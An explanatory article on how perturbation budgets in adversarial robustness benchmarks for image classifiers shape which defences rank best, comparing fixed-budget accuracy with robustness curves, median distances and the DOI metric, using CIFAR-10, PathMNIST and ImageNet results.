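Teymourian and colleagues trained and tested these four methods on CIFAR-10 at four budgets. The table shows accuracy under ten-step PGD, with clean accuracy in brackets.

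| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.5% (90.6%) | 41.9% (87.3%) | 12.1% (86.9%) | 8.9% (83.9%) |
| MultiGrad | 66.5% (87.6%) | 48.2% (80.6%) | 36.7% (73.5%) | 0.0% (74.9%) |
| N-FGSM | 66.4% (87.4%) | 48.7% (79.1%) | 37.5% (69.4%) | 29.2% (61.2%) |
| SORA | 66.9% (87.9%) | 48.6% (79.9%) | 37.3% (72.2%) | 27.1% (67.7%) |

The 48.2% for MultiGrad comes from their main CIFAR-10 results. Their comparison of budgets gives 43.33%, which is probably a copying error, since it matches the method's AutoAttack score.

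At 4/255 and 8/255, three of the methods are within about half a point of one another in robust accuracy. ATAS is noticeably less robust but has the highest clean accuracy, so a researcher could reasonably see it as a different trade-off between the two. At 12/255, ATAS has lost most of its robustness, and its results vary widely between training runs, which suggests that only some of the runs collapsed. MultiGrad still matches the best methods at 12/255 but collapses completely at 16/255.

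The budget therefore largely determines which problems seem serious and which methods seem to work. If 4/255 had become the CIFAR-10 convention, catastrophic overfitting would have seemed a smaller problem, and all four methods would have looked usable. With 16/255, two of them would have looked like failures. The conventional 8/255 happens to be large enough for plain FGSM training to collapse and small enough for most of the proposed remedies to work.

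### The same budget on other images

The standard test can also hide what is new about a method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SORA used its maximum step in all but a few early batches, so its adaptive part had little effect and its robust accuracy was almost the same as that of N-FGSM.

Teymourian and colleagues also ran tests on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with finer textures. The step size changed constantly on these images, and removing the adaptive step reduced accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. The table compares several methods on both datasets under AutoAttack, using the same network design and a budget of 8/255.

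| Training method | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| GradAlign | 42.5% | 0.8% |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 1.9% |
| AAER | 44.0% | 1.9% |
| ELLE | 40.6% | 34.6% |
| SORA | 43.8% | 35.5% |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.2% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 46.5% | 48.3% |

GradAlign, AAER and ELLE are other single-step methods that add a penalty to the training loss. On CIFAR-10, the six single-step methods score within 3.4 points of one another, and ELLE is last. On the medical images in PathMNIST, four have almost no robustness and ELLE is close to the best. A researcher who chose among these methods by their CIFAR-10 scores could easily pick one that fails on PathMNIST.

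The team that proposed SORA ran the comparison using each older method's published settings, which earlier researchers had mostly tuned on standard datasets. Retuning sometimes helps. With half the usual step size, N-FGSM reached 37.1% under PGD on PathMNIST, but the same setting lowered its CIFAR-10 score from 48.7% to 39.8%. GradAlign stayed below 9% at every setting the team tried.

It is also unclear whether 8/255 is a sensible budget for these images. Teymourian and colleagues note that images from different classes are closer together in PathMNIST than in CIFAR-10, which would normally be a reason to use a smaller budget. They still used 8/255 on PathMNIST, and also on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, where it is twice the usual budget. No method in their main comparison exceeded 19% accuracy on that subset under AutoAttack. The 8/255 budget is now used on images for which nobody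 seems to have checked whether changing pixel values by 8 levels preserves the true class.

### Defences built for other attacks

A leaderboard at 8/255 gives no direct credit for robustness at larger budgets, in other norms or against unfamiliar attacks, but research on these goals can still produce a high-ranking defence. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli et al., 2022) aimed at budgets such as 16/255, and its method has the best RobustBench score for a WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone. That rank depends entirely on the method's result at 8/255, and improving only the accuracy at 16/255 would not have raised it.

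A ranking based on one norm doesn't measure robustness in others. One adversarially trained network, which Croce and Hein later fine-tuned, had 48.1% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 but only 7.7% at an L1 budget of 12. A hypothetical network that scored 45% on both tests would be much safer against an attacker who could choose the norm, yet it would rank lower on the L-infinity leaderboard. Training against several norms at once is also difficult, as Tramèr and Boneh found on MNIST.

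A network that is robust within its budget can still be vulnerable to attacks outside all the usual norms. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, lost much of its robust accuracy when the attacker first rotated each digit. A rotation changes many pixels by large amounts without changing the digit, so it lies outside any reasonable L-infinity budget. The original claim of robustness was still correct because it never covered rotations. Under the rules of Carlini and colleagues, the rotation attack is useful evidence about the network but doesn't refute that claim.

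### Did gains at 8/255 carry over?

Gains at 8/255 mostly carry over to somewhat larger budgets. Teymourian and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks from twelve training methods at several budgets. The methods ranked in nearly the same order at 17/255 as at 9/255, excluding plain FGSM, whose network had collapsed. PGD and TRADES were the best two at both budgets, and ELLE and ATAS were the worst two.

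At 3/255 the advantage largely disappears. ATAS had the highest accuracy, at 74.3%, and TRADES was near the bottom, at 69.1%. At small budgets the result depends more on clean accuracy, which training for robustness at 8/255 tends to reduce.

A small gain on the usual test is a poor guide to the size of the gain in another norm. Two ConvNeXt-T networks that Singh, Croce and Hein trained for ImageNet had almost the same accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255 but differed by more than 10 points at an L2 budget of 2.

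A fixed budget was most useful for rejecting defences. An accuracy of 0.16% at 8/255 is strong evidence against a defence, because a network that fails there will also fail at every larger L-infinity budget, and probably under most realistic attacks. A high score is weaker evidence for a defence, because the network may be robust only under that norm and on images like those in CIFAR-10.

Rando and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that a decade of work had not solved even the well-defined problem of robustness within a fixed budget. The newest results support them, since the highest published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is still about 75%, well below the estimated limit of 90%. Most of the gains so far have come from networks that still rely on adversarial training, while most of the alternatives that Tramèr and colleagues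 tested in 2020 added little or nothing.

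## Would a different budget rank the defences differently?

Yes, but small changes around the usual budget mostly reorder defences that were almost tied. On CIFAR-10, ranking 20 networks over all L-infinity budgets at once gives the same top three as testing them at 8/255, but in a different order. The ranking changes more when the budget changes a lot or when the list mixes networks trained for different norms. Several groups have proposed scores that need no fixed ε, but each still requires a similar choice.

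### Robustness curves

A robustness curve shows robust accuracy as a function of the budget. For an image x with true class y, let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ over all permitted δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y.

If the classifier already gets the unaltered image wrong, d(x) is 0. Robust accuracy at any budget is then

RA(ε) = the share of test images with d(x) > ε,

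so a single list of distances gives the whole curve.

A minimum-norm attack searches for d(x) directly, typically tightening its limit after each success and loosening it after each failure. PGD works inside a fixed budget, but a researcher can run it repeatedly to find the smallest budget at which it succeeds. For example, if PGD fools the network at 16 levels, the researcher tries 8 next, and if that fails, 12. Like any robust accuracy measured by attacks, the resulting curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

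Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed these curves to separate the study of robustness from the choice of threshold and norm. An example with invented numbers shows why that might matter. Suppose these are the smallest successful changes, in levels, for two defences on the same ten images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
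| Defence A | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Defence B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 20 | 24 |

Counting the distances above each budget gives the robust accuracies:

| Budget | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 4/255 | 90% | 60% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 50% |
| 12/255 | 20% | 40% |

Defence A wins at 4/255 and 8/255 and loses at 12/255. The order changes at 9/255, only one level above the convention.

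### Crossings found in 2020

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), Dong, Fu and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 networks, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. One network in each group was undefended. To draw curves with fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM, they used a binary search on ε.

Their main example compares TRADES with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Under white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). At the larger budget, an attacker can turn some pairs of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes into the same image. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against rankings at 8/255, where TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3% under an iterative attack.

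Their results also show two CIFAR-10 defences, neither close to the leaders, changing places below 8/255. One adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions, and the other is a certified network trained at 2/255. Under the iterative attack, accuracy fell to 50% at about 4.6 levels for the noisy network and 4.1 for the certified one, so the noisy network was ahead there. At 8/255 it was behind, with 23.5% accuracy against the certified network's 34.3%.

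Changing the attack had a larger effect than this. At 8/255, an ensemble trained for diversity and the Mądry network both scored 56.0% under FGSM. Under the iterative attack, the ensemble scored 12.2% and the Mądry network 48.3%. Dong and colleagues advised researchers to report results mainly as robustness curves, but a curve drawn with FGSM alone would have misled readers about that ensemble.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers from three recent machine-learning conferences. Twelve gave results at only one threshold, and five covered a wide range. The group then tested small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had published. These are the accuracies under PGD:

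| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Certified training | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin training with adversarial examples | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin training for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. Between 4/255 and 8/255, only the bottom two defences swap places, and they are a single point apart at 8/255. The networks had just two convolutional layers, and at least one was trained for a budget of 2/255, so 8/255 was far beyond the budget it was built for.

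Risse and colleagues also proved that there is no general limit to such reversals. For any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. The proof puts one class on the left of a line and the other on the right, with a wide gap between them. One classifier has its boundary at the left edge of the gap and the other at the right edge, so small attacks can fool each classifier only on the images next to its own boundary. Placing those images at suitable distances from the boundaries makes the robustness curves cross as often as desired. Experiments are needed to find out how often the curves cross for real defences.

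### Measuring the whole curve

A curve is only as accurate as the attack behind it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks. They capped each attack at 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. For every image they kept the smallest successful change that any attack had found, which gave a best-known curve for each network. They then scored each attack a by

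optimality(a) = (C·ε₀ − Aₐ) / (C·ε₀ − A*),

where C is the network's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero. Aₐ and A* are the areas under the attack's own curve and the best-known curve, up to ε₀. An attack that finds the smallest known change for every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

No attack averaged a perfect score, and code quality mattered a great deal. One L1 attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original version but about 26% in a public library's version. The library restarted the attack five times instead of once, which used up the queries before the attack could try smaller budgets.

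Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, extended this approach to rank defences. They tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks on 1,000 images, measuring distances in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms and by the number of altered values. They used a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks. Most could restart from random points, and all could target each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

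The attack frontier is the curve built from the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for each image. Running the full pool takes many queries, so the team built combinations of attacks that need fewer. Their algorithm started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack moved the combination furthest toward the frontier per added query. It produced combinations that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The team chose these combinations using 17 of the networks, and the combinations came almost equally close to the frontier on the other 13.

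The defence frontier takes the opposite extreme. For each image, it uses the largest distance achieved by any of the networks, so it describes an imaginary classifier that is as robust on every image as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a network f is

DOI(f) = (area under the curve of f) / (area under the defence frontier),

with both areas running up to the budget at which the defence frontier reaches zero.

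The area under a robustness curve equals the average of the distances d(x), provided that none of them exceeds the upper limit. The index is therefore the network's average distance divided by the frontier's. In the invented example, the averages are 8.4 levels for defence A, 9.4 for defence B and 10.9 for the frontier, so A scores 77% and B scores 86%. B ranks higher, although A does better at 8/255. Because the denominator is the same for all networks, the index ranks them by average distance.

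### Do the leaders change?

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets to see how unstable rankings at a single budget are. On CIFAR-10 in the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet in the L-infinity norm, all ten networks moved by at least two.

These counts are less alarming than they seem, because the ten budgets cover most of the range over which accuracy falls, including values far from any convention. The L2 list is also an unusual mix, since only four of its 20 networks were trained for the L2 norm alone and most were trained for L-infinity.

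A better test of the conventions compares the ranking at the usual budget with the ranking by DOI. The table shows both rankings for the top networks and the one that rises the most places, using the 12,000-query attacks. It lists each network by the first author of the paper that introduced it.

| Test | Network | Accuracy at usual ε | Place | DOI | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | Cui | 67.9% | 1 | 83.8% | 2 |
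| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | Wang | 67.8% | 2 | 83.7% | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | Gowal | 66.7% | 3 | 87.7% | 1 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | Rodríguez-Muñoz | 54.1% | 1 | 75.0% | 4 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | Singh | 54.0% | 2 | 83.9% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | Rade | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | Jiang | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |

On CIFAR-10 in the L-infinity norm, the top three networks at 8/255 differ in accuracy by at most 12 images out of 1,000, a gap that chance could easily produce. Below them, no network with accuracy above zero at 8/255 moves by more than one place when the budget changes.

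The ImageNet leader at 4/255 was ahead by a single image, so losing first place means little. Its fall to fourth is more informative, because another of Singh's networks trailed it by 2.8 points at 4/255 but has a clearly higher DOI, 79.5% against 75.0%. The choice of budget decides which of those two networks looks better.

In the L2 norm, the top-ranked network stays the same, while the one that rises from 14th to third was trained against L1 attacks. In the L1 norm, the top six CIFAR-10 networks rank in the same order at a budget of 12 as they do by DOI.

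Reversing a large lead usually takes a large change of budget. Scionis and colleagues show an L2 crossing between two CIFAR-10 networks that score 70.3% and 58.9% at 0.5 and change order only at some larger budget. They show a similar L-infinity pair on ImageNet, with 54.1% and 45.3% at 4/255, and describe it as the only L-infinity crossing they saw above the usual budget. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rise of the Gowal network, because a network that trails at 8/255 but has a larger average distance must lead at some other budget, probably a larger one.

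Changing the norm changes the ranking far more. The Gowal network ranks first of 20 by DOI in the L-infinity norm but 16th in L2. The Jiang network ranks first in L1 but 16th in L-infinity.

### Ranking by median distance

A public contest had managed without a fixed ε in 2018. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, set out rules under which attackers looked for the smallest L2 change that would fool each defence on TinyImageNet. The attackers saw only the predicted class and could query a defence up to 1,000 times per image. A defence's score was

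median over images of [ the smallest ‖δ‖₂ found by the five best attacks ],

and an attack that failed on an image received the distance to a uniform grey picture instead. Brendel and colleagues (2020), in a later account with the same title, report 352 participants in the defence track. The winning team used TRADES. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, its mean distance was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's, though the official score was the median.

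Schott and colleagues point out that the median distance is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, so nobody has to choose a threshold for it. But it is still one point on the curve, because it fixes the accuracy at 50% where a conventional test fixes the budget. In the invented example, defence A ranks higher on this measure, by 9 levels to 8.5. If the measure were the budget at which accuracy falls to 30%, defence B would rank higher, by 13 levels to 10.

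### The choices that remain

The area under the curve covers every budget up to some limit, and changing the limit can change which defence ranks higher. In the invented example, defence A leads by 8.4 to 8.2 if the limit is 16 levels, but defence B leads by 9.4 to 8.4 if it is 24. For the DOI, the limit depends on the single image that is hardest to attack across all the networks.

The area also weights every level equally. Raising an image's distance from 30 levels to 38 counts as much as raising it from 0 to 8, although a CIFAR-10 picture perturbed by 30 levels may no longer show its original class.

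Measuring the area only up to a limit below that point would help, but the right limit depends on the data. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L-infinity distance between images of different classes in samples of several datasets, and found 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. With a budget of half the traffic-sign distance, about 9 levels, an attacker can turn the two closest signs from different classes into the same image. A limit based on these distances is itself a perturbation budget and would need to be justified as one.

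Clean accuracy also affects the area, since every misclassified clean image has a distance of 0. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that this makes it unfair to compare areas between networks with different clean accuracy. The warning applies mainly when the area is used to measure attacks. For someone choosing a defence, errors on clean images are a disadvantage, so they should probably count.

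Teams can still train with a fixed ε when the score doesn't use one. In the 2018 contest, the second-placed defence trained on PGD examples with a budget of 4, and the third-placed one capped its training perturbations at an L2 length of 2.0. If a leaderboard ranked networks by average distance, teams would presumably look for the training budget that maximised this average, and that value could become the next convention.

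The computation needed for a full robustness curve used to be a strong argument for testing at one budget. In 2020 Risse and colleagues called these curves very computationally intensive for large networks and datasets. The newer attacks have weakened this argument. On the Gowal network, AutoAttack used 6,558 queries per image to obtain a single figure, 66.5% at 8/255. The combination from Scionis and colleagues that used the fewest queries produced the whole curve with 4,000 per image and gave 66.7% at the same budget. AutoAttack still needs far fewer queries on weak defences, where few images survive its opening attack. In the L-infinity norm, it was also stronger than even the 12,000-query combination, by an average of 0.2 points on the 13 networks kept for testing.

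A single accuracy at a stated budget remains easier to refute than a DOI. Anyone with the network and the test images can check a claim of 66.7% at 8/255. A DOI of 87.7% also depends on the distances measured for 19 other networks, and adding a more robust network to the list would lower it. Scionis and colleagues fixed and published their list for this reason. Their pool of attacks also has no gradient-free attack like AutoAttack's Square Attack, so a defence that hides its gradients could score too high.

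Publishing the curve of robust accuracy against budget, alongside the accuracy at the usual budget, avoids most of these problems. An attacker can test the accuracy claimed at each budget, and readers can see whether a defence that leads at 8/255 still leads at 6/255 or 10/255.
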